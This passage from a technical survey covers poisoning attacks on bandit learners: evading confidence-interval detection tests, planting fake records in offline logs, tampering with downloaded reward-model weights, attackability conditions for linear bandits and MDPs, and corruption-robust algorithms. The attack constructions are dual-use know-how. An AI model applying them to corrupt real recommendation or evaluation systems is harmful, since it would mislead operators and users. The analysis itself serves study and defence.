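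*Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) compares swapping arms with two other attacks on learners that also use information about each visitor. Altering rewards is easier than swapping arms, because the attacker controls what the learner receives. Altering the information about the visitor is harder, because the attacker has to act before the learner chooses.

### A learner that checks its own records

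The detection test of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, takes each successive average of an arm's rewards, forms an interval extending β(N) on either side of it, and reports an attack when the intervals have no point in common. False alarms are rare because, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval computed from genuine rewards contains the arm's true mean.

In the problem with means 1 and 0 and σ = 0.1, the test catches the 2018 attack on UCB as soon as the attacker changes a reward. The attacker leaves each arm's first reward unchanged, so if we ignore noise, the better arm's first reward is 1 and the arm's interval runs from 0.69 to 1.31. In round 3, the attacker lowers the average of that arm's first two rewards to −0.72. The new interval runs from −0.98 to −0.47, so the two intervals don't overlap.

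A more careful attacker could lower the average gradually, but the first interval never goes away. If the first recorded reward is r₁, the average after N pulls has to stay above

r₁ − β(1) − β(N)

to avoid an alarm. As N grows, this limit rises towards r₁ − β(1), which is 0.69 in the example. The target's mean is 0, so the better arm will continue to look better.

The attacker could try raising the target's rewards instead, but this is expensive. Let g be the amount by which r₁ exceeds μ_K + β(1). Wang and colleagues prove that if the test raises no alarm, then with high probability UCB pulls the target at most

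max{ 3C/g, 81σ² log T/g², (π²K/3δ)^(2/5) }

times, where C is the attack cost. The first term covers an attacker who raises the target's average, and the second covers pulls that UCB makes because of the target's bonus. In the example, g is about 0.69, so an attacker who wants the target pulled in nearly all of 100,000 rounds has to change the rewards by a total of about 23,000. For ε-greedy with enough exploration, there is a similar bound with an extra term for random picks.

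### How the first reward decides the outcome

Wang and colleagues give an attack that succeeds within the test's limits if r₁ is less than β(1) above the target's mean. The attacker leaves the first arm's first reward unchanged and afterwards keeps that arm's average at about the lowest level the test allows. For every other non-target arm, the attacker lowers the first reward enough to put the arm well below the first arm, then subtracts the same amount from each of its later rewards. Subtracting a constant shifts all the arm's averages equally, so the test is no more likely to raise an alarm than without an attack.

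The outcome therefore depends on luck as well as the gap between the first arm and the target. The table shows how often r₁ is low enough for two arms with normally distributed rewards, if σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the learner pulls the better arm first.

| Gap between the better arm and the target | Chance that the first reward is low enough |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 19% |
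| 0.5 | 3% |

Even when r₁ is low enough, the attack can be slow. Let s be the amount by which r₁ falls short of μ_K + β(1). Against UCB, the bound on pulls of the first arm is about 9σ² log T/s². Over 100,000 rounds, this is about 82 pulls if r₁ is 0.2 above the target's mean and about 6,700 if it is 0.3 above. Against ε-greedy, the bound on the cost grows faster as s shrinks, in proportion to 1/s⁴ instead of 1/s². When s is small, ε-greedy takes longer to start preferring the target, because the target gets no bonus and its average has to overtake the first arm's.

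All this assumes that the attacker doesn't change r₁. It could avoid the problem by subtracting a large enough constant from every reward of the first arm, starting with r₁. But in round 1 it has not yet seen a reward from the target, and the means could be any distance apart, so it doesn't know how large the constant must be. An attacker who knows an upper limit on the gaps doesn't have this difficulty. Neither does Zuo's attacker, because Zuo assumes that the learner pulls the target first.

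The attacker also avoids the difficulty when rewards have a known minimum. On the news site, the attacker can erase every click on A from the first display onwards. A's average is then always 0, so all its intervals contain 0 and the test never raises an alarm. A much simpler check would detect that an article had gone 15,000 displays without a click.

The test's effectiveness also depends on the learner. Wang and colleagues construct a learner with logarithmic regret that an attacker can always steer without making an alarm more likely than it would be by chance. Because they built it for this purpose, it is weak evidence about algorithms in use. They also prove a limit like the one above for learners, including UCB, that reliably do well whenever their averages are close to the true means. The proof applies only if r₁ exceeds the target's mean by more than 2β(1). They leave open what a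 learner should do after an alarm.

*Learning to Attack* (2026) describes an attack on learners that use information about each visitor. The attacker alters that information instead of the rewards, and runs its own bandit algorithm to learn three weights: how strongly to favour the target, how closely the altered data should resemble normal data, and how much to avoid sudden changes from one round to the next.

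## Fake records planted before learning starts

A learner with no data has to pull inferior arms to learn that they are inferior. Operators can avoid some of these pulls by starting the learner on logged data. Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, give the example of a recommendation system, whose next version can learn from the preferences users have already shown. This is easy for UCB because it needs only each arm's average reward and number of pulls, and it can compute both from the log.

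Shivaswamy and Joachims showed in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with History* (2012) that about log T past records can reduce a learner's regret from logarithmic to constant. On the news site, UCB shows article B about 122,000 times in the first million rounds. If the log already holds about that many displays of B, and plenty of A, UCB needs little further exploration. But it then relies on the log instead of testing the articles again, so it is slow to correct for a false log.

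### The smallest edit to the stored rewards

Liu and Shroff compute the smallest edit to a log that makes the learner choose the target arm next. In their example, a news site serves visitors all day and updates its algorithm at night. Before the update, the attacker may change any stored reward by any amount but can't add or delete records. Liu and Shroff measure the edit by the sum of the squared changes, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

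Let eₛ be the change to record s. Against ε-greedy, the attacker solves

minimise Σₛ eₛ²

subject to (edited average of K) ≥ (edited average of i) + ξ for every other arm i,

where ξ is a small positive margin that prevents ties. Against UCB, the condition compares scores instead of averages:

(edited average of K) + 3σ√(log(T+1)/N_K) ≥ (edited average of i) + 3σ√(log(T+1)/Nᵢ) + ξ.

Here T is the number of rounds in the log. The edit doesn't change the record counts N_K and Nᵢ, so the bonuses are constants and every condition is linear in the changes. Minimising a sum of squares under linear conditions is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. A solution always exists, because the attacker can lower the other arms' rewards as far as necessary. Even so, ε-greedy may pick another arm at random in the next round.

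With two arms, if the edit has to close a distance D, the attacker raises each of the target's rewards by D·N₁/(N₁ + N_K) and lowers each of the other arm's rewards by D·N_K/(N₁ + N_K). The arm with fewer records therefore gets the larger change per record. Suppose that, in the problem with means 1 and 0 and σ = 0.1, an ε-greedy log holds 990 records of the better arm and 10 of the target. The attacker adds 0.99 to each of the target's rewards and subtracts 0.01 from each of the other arm's.

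A 1,000-round log produced by UCB would usually contain only one record of the target arm. Because the target has so few records, UCB gives it a large exploration bonus, which already closes most of the distance between its score and the better arm's. Adding 0.24 to that one reward is then almost enough on its own to make UCB choose the target. But if UCB updates after every round, this edit gains the attacker only one pull, because the next genuine reward is about 0 and UCB returns to the better arm.

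If the site updates only at night, it shows the target for a whole day. By the following night, the log holds a day of real rewards of zero for the target. After 1,000 such rounds, the attacker would have to change about 2,000 stored rewards by 0.5 each to make the site show the target for another day.

Under Thompson sampling, the attacker can only make the target likely to win the next round. With more than two arms, the exact probability is an awkward integral. Liu and Shroff replace it with a stricter condition, which adds up each rival's chance of drawing a higher value than the target:

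Σᵢ Φ( (edited average of i − edited average of K) / (σ√(1/Nᵢ + 1/N_K)) ) ≤ δ.

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. The paper has σ³ in place of σ because it divides each average by σ² before drawing. The edits that satisfy this condition and keep the target's average highest form a convex set, so software can still find the smallest such edit. With the 990 and 10 records above and δ = 0.05, the target's average must lead by about 0.05.

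### Tampering with the model that scores the log

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) describes an attacker who changes the model that computes rewards instead of the records. An operator uses a bandit algorithm to find the best of several image generators. Each generator is an arm, a pull takes its next stored image, and a reward model scores the image. Operators often download reward models from public sites, so the attacker could supply a copy with slightly altered weights.

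Suppose the reward model is linear, scoring an image with features X as w·X, and the attacker changes the weights from w to w + v. UCB's averages are then linear in v, and finding the smallest v is again a quadratic program. To dictate every pull after the first K, the attacker must satisfy (T − K)(K − 1) conditions, or 194 for three arms and 100 rounds. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this is possible with probability 1 if the images have more features than there are conditions and vary in every direction.

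They also prove, under stronger assumptions, that the length of v is at most of order

√(T³ log T · log d / (Kd)),

where d is the number of features. More features make the attack easier because the averages of a few images then differ by chance in many ways, and the attacker can put weight on whichever differences favour the wrong generator. The bound itself is loose. With three arms, 100 rounds and w of length 1, it falls below 1 only at about 26 million features, ignoring constants. In simulations with 1,000 features, a change of length about 0.3 was enough, even against a learner designed to resist corruption.

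Hosseini and colleagues also attacked two public reward models, using stored images from five generators. For about 80% of prompts, the success rate was between 90% and 100%. Random changes to the weights had almost no effect. The attack depends on the order of the stored images, so shuffling half of them before the run made it much less successful but did not stop it completely.

### Planting records that must last

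In that evaluation, the learner never collects new data. Zeng and colleagues study the harder case in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, where the learner goes live after the attacker has planted valid records and lost access. Each planted record adds one to the attack's cost. The attacker sees the genuine log and knows the learner's rule, the range of rewards and the final round T. UCB counts every logged record as a round, so the planted ones use up part of T. The attack must make UCB pull the target arm in every live round, with probability at least 1 − δ.

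Another version of the restaurant app example has T = 1,000,000 and σ = 1/2. No guest ever likes restaurant B, the target, and the log holds hardly any genuine records. The attacker plants 39,600 thumbs-up for B and 19,800 thumbs-down for A.

The fake praise loses its effect as the app keeps recommending B and guests keep disliking it. B's average is 1 at launch, 0.28 after 100,000 live recommendations and 0.04 at the end. The fake criticism of A keeps its effect, because the app never recommends A and so receives no genuine reviews of it. A's average stays at 0, and its bonus rises only from 0.035 to 0.040 as log t grows. (An attacker who could return during the run, as in Zeng and colleagues' 2025 attack, could top up the records.)

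### Dividing the records between praise and criticism

Let ρ be the height above the lowest possible reward at which the attacker wants to keep the target's average until round T. If the target's true mean is at the minimum, this takes about ρT/R fake records with the highest reward, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. Each rival's average can be pushed down to the minimum, but its bonus must also stay below ρ. By UCB's formula, the rival then needs about 9σ² log T/ρ² records. The total is

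ρT/R + 9σ²(K − 1) log T/ρ².

The table gives this estimate for the app at three values of ρ.

| Height ρ | Thumbs-up for B | Thumbs-down for A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 77,700 | 97,700 |
| 0.0396 | 39,600 | 19,800 | 59,400 |
| 0.08 | 80,000 | 4,900 | 84,900 |

The middle row is the minimum. In general, the best height is

ρ = (18Rσ²(K − 1) log T/T)^(1/3),

and the smallest total is

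3·(9σ²(K − 1)T² log T/(4R²))^(1/3).

For the app, this is 3 × (7.77 × 10¹²)^(1/3), or about 59,400 records. Raising ρ by 1% adds 1% to the praise but cuts the criticism by 2%, so the attacker gains from raising ρ until there is twice as much praise as criticism. At that point, two thirds of the records go to the target.

The formula omits some smaller terms. In this example, Zeng and colleagues' construction plants about 41,250 thumbs-up and 15,200 thumbs-down, so B's share is 73%. It needs fewer thumbs-down than the formula gives because B still has a bonus of about 0.006 after a million rounds, so A's score can be slightly higher.

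Restaurant A's quality makes almost no difference, because the app never learns it. Adding rivals also takes fewer extra fake records than one might expect, because each thumbs-up for B helps against all of them. With ten rivals instead of one, the formula gives about 128,000 records, of which 85,000 praise B and 4,300 criticise each rival.

The attacker has to choose T in advance, and the attack stops working soon after that round. If the app in the table's middle row kept running, B's average would fall far enough for the app to choose A again at about round 1,165,000. Guests who liked A would then raise its score with each visit, and the app would keep choosing A.

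### Why praise is no longer wasteful

Jun and colleagues object to raising the target's rewards because the cost grows in proportion to T. That objection still holds if the attacker leaves the rivals alone. To keep B ahead of a restaurant that 90% of guests like, more than nine tenths of B's records would have to be fake. Once the attacker has pushed A down to the minimum, B needs an average of only 0.04. This required average also falls as T grows, so the number of fake records praising B grows like T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor.

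Criticism alone would require far more fake records here, because it can't push A's average below 0. If both restaurants' averages are 0, UCB picks the one with fewer records. For B to stay ahead throughout, A would need about as many records as B has at the end, so the attacker would have to plant about 500,000.

Praise stops paying when the target is good enough. On the news site, where article B has a click rate of 4%, a fake click on B would save less than one of the 15,000 or so fake non-clicks on A. If B's click rate were 1%, non-clicks alone would take about 122,000 records, while a mix with about 24,000 fake clicks on B would take about 44,000. (These figures ignore noise.)

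### The lower and upper bounds

Zeng and colleagues prove that no attack can do much better. They look at the last round, as Zuo does for attacks during learning. If the target's mean is at the minimum, n_K praising records can keep its score only about R·n_K/T above the minimum by then. UCB still has to prefer it to every rival, so each rival's bonus must be no larger than that. If M is the total number of criticising records, these requirements together give, to leading order,

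n_K² · M ≥ 9σ²(K − 1)T² log T/R².

Under this condition, n_K + M is smallest when n_K = 2M, which gives the total above. Any attack close to this minimum must therefore place about two thirds of its records on the target. Zeng and colleagues show that some fixed share must go to the target even if the attacker tolerates a limited number of pulls of other arms and uses a constant factor more records than the minimum.

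For other targets, let h be the distance between the target's mean and the lowest reward, and let S = T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). Every successful attack of this kind needs a number of records of order at least

K log T / max(h, S/T)²,

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/T. When h is much smaller than S/T, this is of order S. When h is a fixed distance above zero, it is only of order K log T.

The upper bound has the same form, but with h replaced by ε, the height that the attacker can establish from the genuine log. To find ε, the attacker takes the target's genuine average and subtracts 2β(N), where N is the number of genuine records, and then the lowest reward. If the result is negative, ε is zero. The two bounds are of the same order only if the log is informative enough for ε to be comparable to h.

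Suppose guests like B 80% of the time, as in the earlier restaurant example. With δ = 0.05, the attacker needs about 38 genuine reviews of B before ε rises above zero. With only five, the attacker plants about 56,500 records because the construction assumes that nobody likes B. With about 370 reviews, ε is 0.5, and the attacker needs a single thumbs-up for B and about 120 thumbs-down for A. If A also has 370 genuine reviews and 90% of them are positive, the number of thumbs-down rises to about 640.

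The difference between the two cases grows with the number of rounds. For a hundred million rounds, the 120 thumbs-down rise to about 165, while the 59,400 records for a restaurant that nobody likes rise to about 1.4 million. As a share of the rounds, though, those records fall from 6% to 1.4%.

The theorems assume that the genuine log stays small as T grows. Zeng and colleagues leave the case of larger logs unresolved because extra genuine records both hinder and help the attacker. They make an arm's average harder to shift, but they also reduce its bonus, so the attacker needs fewer fake records to reduce it.

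### Thompson sampling and ε-greedy

For Thompson sampling with draws of variance 1/N, Zeng and colleagues give an attack of the same order with the same two-to-one division. Criticism of a rival works in the same way because the spread of the draws shrinks like 1/√N, as the UCB bonus does. For an app with a restaurant that nobody likes, the leading formula gives about 76,000 records at δ = 0.05. Zeng and colleagues do not prove a matching lower bound for this learner.

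ε-greedy has no bonus to wear down, but its random picks will bring in genuine rewards for every rival. If a rival gets at most B random picks, all with the highest reward, it needs about RB/ρ criticising records to keep its average below ρ. This falls more slowly as ρ rises than UCB's 1/ρ², so the best division is half praise and half criticism. The total is about

2√(T(K − 1)B).

If the learner explores with probability cK/t in round t, the attacker needs on the order of √(TK log T) planted records, which grows more slowly than the cost against UCB. For two arms, a million rounds and c = 1, that is about 10,000 records. This estimate overstates the number needed, because planted records also advance the round number, so the learner explores less often after launch.

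Zeng and colleagues extend the attack to any learner with a known limit on how often it pulls an arm whose average stays below another's. If those limits add up to o(T) and the genuine log is small, the attack cost is also o(T).

### Whether the learner can distrust its log

All these attacks assume that the learner gives a logged record the same weight as a live one. Even a log with no fake records can mislead the learner if it comes from different conditions. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, give the example of a company that launches a product in Singapore and has sales data from the United States.

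A learner can't both benefit from a good log and be as safe as ordinary UCB when the log is misleading, unless it has some information about how wrong the log can be. The proof compares two problems with identical logs that make arm 1 look better. The log is right in the first problem, but in the second, arm 2 is slightly better in live use. A learner that relies on the log to explore arm 2 less than UCB would in the first problem explores it too little in the second to notice that it is better.

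Cheung and Lyu's own algorithm, MIN-UCB, therefore requires a limit V on the difference between each arm's logged and live means. For each arm, it computes one score from live data alone and another from all the data, with an allowance for V, and uses the lower score. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) uses a similar pair of estimates for a learner that only has to identify the best arm.

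MIN-UCB was designed for outdated data. Fake praise for restaurant B would soon stop working against it, because B's live score would fall as guests complained. Fake criticism of A would still lower A's combined score unless V were large, and a large V would make even a genuine log of little use.

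## Linear problems in which some arms cannot be forced

The attacks described so far exploit the arms being unrelated. The learner can't infer anything about article B from a reward for article A, so the attacker can make A look as bad as necessary without conflicting with B's genuine rewards. Many learners explore less by assuming that the arms' rewards are related. False rewards for one arm then have to be consistent with the genuine rewards of another.

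In a linear bandit, each arm a has a known feature vector x_a, and its mean reward is

μ_a = x_a · θ,

where θ is a parameter vector that the learner doesn't know and that all arms share. On a news site, the features might record how much of an article is about sport and how much about politics, and θ how much each subject adds to the click rate. A click on one sports article then changes the learner's estimate for every other sports article.

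LinUCB, the standard learner for this problem, estimates θ by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on long parameter vectors). It then pulls the arm with the highest value of

x_a · θ̂ + α√(x_aᵀ A⁻¹ x_a),

where θ̂ is the estimate, α is a slowly growing factor, and the matrix A sums x xᵀ over all past pulls and adds the penalty. The second term is a bonus like UCB's, but it also shrinks when the learner pulls other arms with similar features.

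### When the target gives the best arm away

Suppose θ is (1, 0), the best arm is (1, 0) and the target is (0.5, 0), so the arms' mean rewards are 1 and 0.5. Any parameter vector that fits the target's genuine rewards must have 1 as its first coordinate, so it also gives the best arm a mean reward of 1. Changing the second coordinate doesn't help the attacker, because both arms have a zero there.

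If the attacker lowers the best arm's rewards, LinUCB chooses the target only when both arms' scores are negative, because the best arm's features are exactly twice the target's and its score is therefore always twice the target's score. Ignoring noise, every target pull adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the sum that determines the estimate's sign. To keep the estimate negative, the attacker has to remove at least 0.25 from the best arm's rewards for every pull of the target, or about 250,000 over a million rounds.

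The protection requires a learner that uses the features. Ordinary UCB ignores them, so an attacker could steer it on the same two arms with a total change of order √(log T).

If the best arm is instead (1, 1) and everything else stays the same, its mean is still 1, but the second coordinate of θ now affects that mean without affecting the target's. Under the false parameter (1, −1), the target's mean is still 0.5 and the best arm's is 0. If the attacker subtracts 1 from each of the best arm's rewards, the data fit this parameter perfectly, and LinUCB settles on the target.

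### The exact condition

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, turn this reasoning into a test. They split θ into two parts. The part along the target's feature vector x_K, written θ∥, is what the target's rewards reveal, so the attacker has to keep it. The attacker replaces the rest with a vector v of its choice, which it finds by solving

maximise ε

subject to x_K · θ∥ ≥ ε + x_a · (θ∥ + v) for every other arm a,

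x_K · v = 0,

‖θ∥ + v‖ ≤ 1.

The first constraint makes the target's mean exceed every other arm's by at least ε, and the second keeps the target's mean unchanged. An attacker can force the target on every low-regret learner if and only if ε*, the maximum value of ε, is positive. With the best arm at (1, 0), ε* is −0.5.

The cap on length can make the program give the wrong answer. The true θ in the example already has length 1, so the cap excludes (1, −1), and the program would wrongly suggest that nobody can deceive LinUCB about the arm (1, 1). Halving θ and both feature vectors divides every mean by four, keeps the arms in the same order and brings the deceptive parameter within the cap. ε* is then about 0.31. The cap prevents the attack only if the learner knows that θ can't be longer than 1, because it could then work out from the target's rewards alone that θ's second coordinate is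 zero.

Unrelated arms correspond to feature vectors at right angles to one another. The attacker can then lower each rival separately, so every target is attackable, as earlier work had found. (The proof by Wang and colleagues lets v be as long as necessary.)

An arm that is no better than the target can still protect the learner. In an example from the same paper, θ is (1, 1) and the target is arm 1. (These vectors also need scaling down to fit the program.)

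| Arm | Features | True mean | Mean under (−2, 1) | Mean under (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Arm 1's rewards fix the parameter's second coordinate at 1. If the first coordinate is c, arm 2 has a mean reward of 2 + c and arm 3 has a mean reward of 2 − c, so at least one of them has a mean reward of 2 or more. The attacker could use the parameter (−2, 1) if arm 3 were absent, but that parameter makes arm 3 look like the best arm by far.

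However, the table's last column shows that an attacker can force arm 3 itself. The parameter (−1, 0) leaves arm 3's mean at 1 and puts both other arms below it. The learner then loses 2 in nearly every round, the same as it would have lost on arm 1. A negative ε* protects against only one target, so an operator who cares about lost reward has to solve the program for every inferior arm.

### Why no cheap attack works when the test fails

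When ε* is positive, the solution gives the attack. The attacker replaces the reward on every non-target pull with x_a · (θ∥ + v) plus fresh random noise and leaves the target's rewards unchanged. As with the oracle attack on unrelated arms, the learner then faces an ordinary problem in which the target is best, so the attack cost is o(T).

Proving the converse requires only one low-regret learner that cannot be forced, and Wang and colleagues show that LinUCB is one. Suppose that ε* ≤ 0 but an attack of cost o(T) still makes LinUCB pull the target in T − o(T) rounds. Nearly all the data are then genuine rewards from the target, so LinUCB's estimate along the target's direction converges to θ∥, whatever the attacker does elsewhere.

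LinUCB's exploration bonuses also make the attack harder. The target's bonus shrinks to order √(log T/T), while an arm that points in another direction keeps a bonus of order √(log T/m), where m is the number of non-target pulls. The second bonus is much larger because m is a vanishing share of T. LinUCB can therefore pick the target late in the run only if the target's estimated mean is strictly higher than every other arm's. The rest of LinUCB's estimate would then be a vector v that satisfies the program with ε above zero, which contradicts the assumption.

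The estimate must also stay within the cap in the last step, so the proof uses a ridge penalty large enough to keep the estimate's length below 1. The theorem concerns the limit of long runs and doesn't establish how many rounds an attacker with a given budget can disrupt before the genuine rewards outweigh the attack.

### Finding out whether an attack is possible

An attacker who doesn't know θ can't solve the program at the start, because solving it requires the target's mean. Wang and colleagues propose an attack in two stages. For the first T₁ rounds, the attacker replaces every reward with one generated from a parameter under which the target is clearly best. The learner then pulls the target most of the time, and the attacker records the target's genuine rewards. In the second stage, the attacker estimates the target's mean from these rewards, solves the program with that estimate,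 and gives up if the answer is not positive.

If the answer is positive, the attacker switches to the parameter it has found. At the first target pull of the second stage, it cancels the false rewards it gave the target earlier with one large correction. A longer first stage improves the estimate but increases the attack cost. Against LinUCB, the best choice is T₁ = √T, which gives a total attack cost of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Robust Phase Elimination, the learner from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), raises this only to order T^(4/5).

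For a million rounds, these orders are about 32,000 and 63,000, ignoring constants, whereas a few units can be enough against UCB with unrelated arms. A learner could also detect the switch between stages, because it changes the distribution of rewards. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who doesn't know θ could use one attack against every low-regret learner.

### When each arm has its own parameter

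*Linear contextual* bandits, a closely related model, lack this protection. The feature vector describes the visitor, and each arm has its own unknown parameter vector, so rewards from one arm give no information about another. The attack described earlier from *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, which makes every non-target arm appear to have a mean reward of zero, therefore forces any target whose mean reward is positive for every visitor. Under this attack, LinUCB pulls non-target arms at most on the order of (log T)² times.

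The same paper gives an attack that changes the visitor's feature vector but not the rewards. When LinUCB is about to pick a non-target arm, the attacker multiplies the vector by 2/ν, where ν is a known lower limit on the target's mean reward. If every visitor clicks on the target article with a probability of at least 4%, the factor is 50. Both parts of each LinUCB score grow by this factor, so the choice of arm stays the same. But the learner then receives an ordinary reward for a much larger feature vector, which makes its estimate of the arm's parameter small. Since no mean exceeds 1, the arm's apparent mean falls to about ν/2 or less. The attack cost is at most of order (log T)³ if the enlarged vectors stay within the range the learner is designed for.

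Geometry also limits an attacker that controls the data of only one visitor, for example through malware on that person's computer. LinUCB keeps a set of plausible parameters for each arm. The attacker can make LinUCB choose the target for this visitor only if the target's set contains a point outside the convex hull of the other arms' sets (the smallest convex region that contains them all). Otherwise, some other arm scores at least as high whatever data the attacker supplies. Few arms had this protection in the paper's tests. Only 5% of the true parameter vectors lay inside the hull of the others in joke ratings, 8% in film ratings and 20% in simulated data.

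### Choices that change the next state

In a Markov decision process, each action affects the next state as well as the reward. For instance, a video site's recommendation may change what the viewer wants to watch next. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each, and the attacker wants it to follow a target policy π†, which assigns an action to every state. In the linear version, each pair of state s and action a has a feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries. The mean reward at step h is φ(s, a) · θ_h, and the probabilities of the next state are also linear in φ(s, a).

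Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extend the exact condition to this setting. Their attacker picks false reward parameters θ′_h, one for each step. Let Q′(s, a) be the total reward that the learner would then expect from taking action a in state s and following π† afterwards. The program is

maximise ε

subject to Q′(s, π†(s)) ≥ ε + Q′(s, a) for every other action a,

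φ(s, π†(s)) · θ′_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h,

‖θ′_h‖ ≤ √d,

where the first two constraints apply at every step h and in every state s that the target policy can reach then. With a single step, this gives the condition for linear bandits.

If the maximum is positive, the attacker alters rewards only when the learner deviates from the target policy, and every low-regret learner deviates in o(T) episodes. If it is negative, no attack of cost o(T) can make LSVI-UCB follow the target policy in T − o(T) episodes. LSVI-UCB is a learner that estimates Q by ridge regression, working backwards from the last step, and adds a bonus as LinUCB does.

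Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe the learner as standard, but their proof requires a ridge penalty of 4HS√(dt) in episode t, where S is the number of states, which is much larger than the usual 1. For this version, they prove a regret bound of order T^(3/4). Their full proof covers only the case where the program's maximum is negative. When the maximum is exactly zero, they give a short argument that applies only to attacks of the kind the program describes.

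When an episode has several steps, some target policies cannot be forced even if no two actions share features. Suppose an episode starts at random in state A or B and then moves to state C or D. The first step gives no reward, C gives a reward of 0, and D gives a reward of 1. The learner can go to either C or D from A, but only to D from B. If the target policy goes from A to C, it visits both C and D, so the attacker has to leave the rewards there unchanged. The attacker can still lower the first-step reward for going from A to D, but if it can change any single reward by at most 0.6, it cannot offset the difference of 1 between D and C.

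Without state B, the target policy would never visit the better room. The attacker could then also lower that room's reward by 0.6, and the target policy would come out ahead by 0.2. (This example replaces the cap on length with a cap on each change, which the authors say their proof also allows.)

They also give a two-stage attack that doesn't require knowing the parameters, with a cost of order T^(3/4). This guarantee depends on many conditions, including that the attacker can certify that the first stage succeeded. If the procedure reports failure, a different attack might still work.

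### Choosing several arms at once

In a combinatorial bandit, the learner picks a set of basic arms in each round, such as a list of films or the road segments of a route, and sees a result for each arm in the set. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses an attacker who sets the result of every arm outside the target set to zero. The number of altered results may grow at most polynomially with the number of basic arms. The attack succeeds within this limit if the target set's true mean reward is higher than the best that any other set could earn after the change. If it is lower, some low-regret learner resists every attack within the limit.

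For ranked lists and spanning trees (the cheapest links that connect a network), the target under attack never does worse than an alternative, so an attacker can force any target except when there are ties. For routes, the learner minimises travel cost, and the most the attacker can do is raise the cost of each segment outside the target route to the maximum of 1. If the target route has three segments costing 0.9 each, its total is 2.7, while a two-segment alternative still costs only 2, so the attacker cannot force the target.

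Balasubramanian and colleagues also construct a problem that is attackable only by someone who already knows the means. The attacker can force only one of its many possible target sets. An attacker who doesn't know the means has to find that set by steering the learner to one set after another. Each move requires outweighing the false data from all the earlier ones, so the amount of false data needed grows exponentially with the number of sets. The example is artificial, and they note that attackers of ranked lists and spanning trees don't need to know the means.

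### When the linear model is only approximate

Real rewards are rarely an exact linear function of a few features, and the protection can depend on that exactness. If the best arm in the first example were (1, 0.01) instead of (1, 0), the parameter (1, −60) would give the target a mean reward of 0.5 and the best arm 0.4. Only a cap on the length of θ would rule out this deception, and the operator would have to know the cap and build it into the learner.

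LinUCB resists the attacker in the original example because it relies more on the linear model than on the best arm's own rewards. This is harmful if the model is wrong. Suppose the arm (1, 0) has a true mean reward of 0.3 and the arm (0.5, 0) has one of 0.5. Even with no attacker, LinUCB gives the first arm twice the score of the second and keeps pulling it, losing 0.2 per round. An operator could avoid this by giving each arm its own extra feature, but the attacker could then use those features to lower the estimated reward of each non-target arm separately.

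Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested this directly on simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run. They trained a neural network to produce approximately linear descriptions of the tasks. Because training is partly random, the same task yielded some descriptions that the program classed as attackable and others that it classed as robust. They collected 100 of each kind per task, partly by stopping the training early, and attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes.

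In the three main tasks, the learner adopted the attacker's behaviour in 97% to 100% of the cases classed as attackable and in 7% to 12% of those classed as robust. The program predicted the outcome well, but its predictions apply only to a particular description of the task. An operator who retrains the network could lose the protection even if the task stays the same.

In a separate test on artificial linear problems, the researchers added noise to the program's inputs. Noise in the reward parameters seldom changed the verdict unless the maximum was within 0.1 of zero, and noise in the transition probabilities never changed it. Noise in the feature vectors often reversed the verdict, even at low levels. Of these inputs, the features are the ones that an operator of a real system usually has to approximate.

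The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes this kind of robustness as "a strong safeguard" under approximate linearity, although its theoretical section notes that no guarantee may hold for the original, non-linear environment. The theoretical section's caveat is better supported. An operator can use the program to see which targets would be hard to force if the model were right, but a negative ε* is not enough reason to leave rewards unprotected.

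## Learners designed to withstand altered rewards

While some linear learners resist an attack because of how their arms happen to be related, other learners are designed to resist by choosing arms on the assumption that some rewards are false. Most of these designs started from the corruption model, in which the adversary commits to its changes before the learner pulls an arm.

### Diluting false rewards by choosing at random

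Lykouris and colleagues start from a simple learner called active arm elimination. It pulls the arms in turn and drops an arm for good once its average reward is clearly below another's. An adversary can defeat it by falsifying a few early rewards of the best arm, because the learner never returns to an arm it has dropped.

When the budget C is known, their remedy is to run two copies of this learner. In each round, a random draw selects the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The selected copy chooses the arm, and only that copy learns from the reward. The adversary commits to its changes before the draw, so only about 1/C of their total reaches the slow copy. With C = 1,000, the changes that reach it total at most 6 with probability 95%, and slightly wider confidence intervals can absorb that. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too, so if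 the fast copy wrongly settles on an inferior arm, the slow copy eventually eliminates that arm.

A learner that doesn't know the amount of corruption C runs about log₂ T copies and lets copy ℓ choose the arm with probability 2^(−ℓ). One of the copies is then chosen rarely enough to tolerate the actual corruption. But that copy receives only about 1/C of the genuine rewards, so it takes about C times as long to rule out an inferior arm. The regret bound therefore includes the product of C, the number of arms, and the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms, where Δ is each arm's gap to the best one.

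Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this product with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR, divides the run into epochs of growing length and estimates every gap from the previous epoch alone. Within an epoch it picks arms at random, with each arm's expected number of pulls proportional to 1/(estimated gap)². Even an arm that looks bad gets some pulls in every epoch, so false data can mislead the learner for only a limited time.

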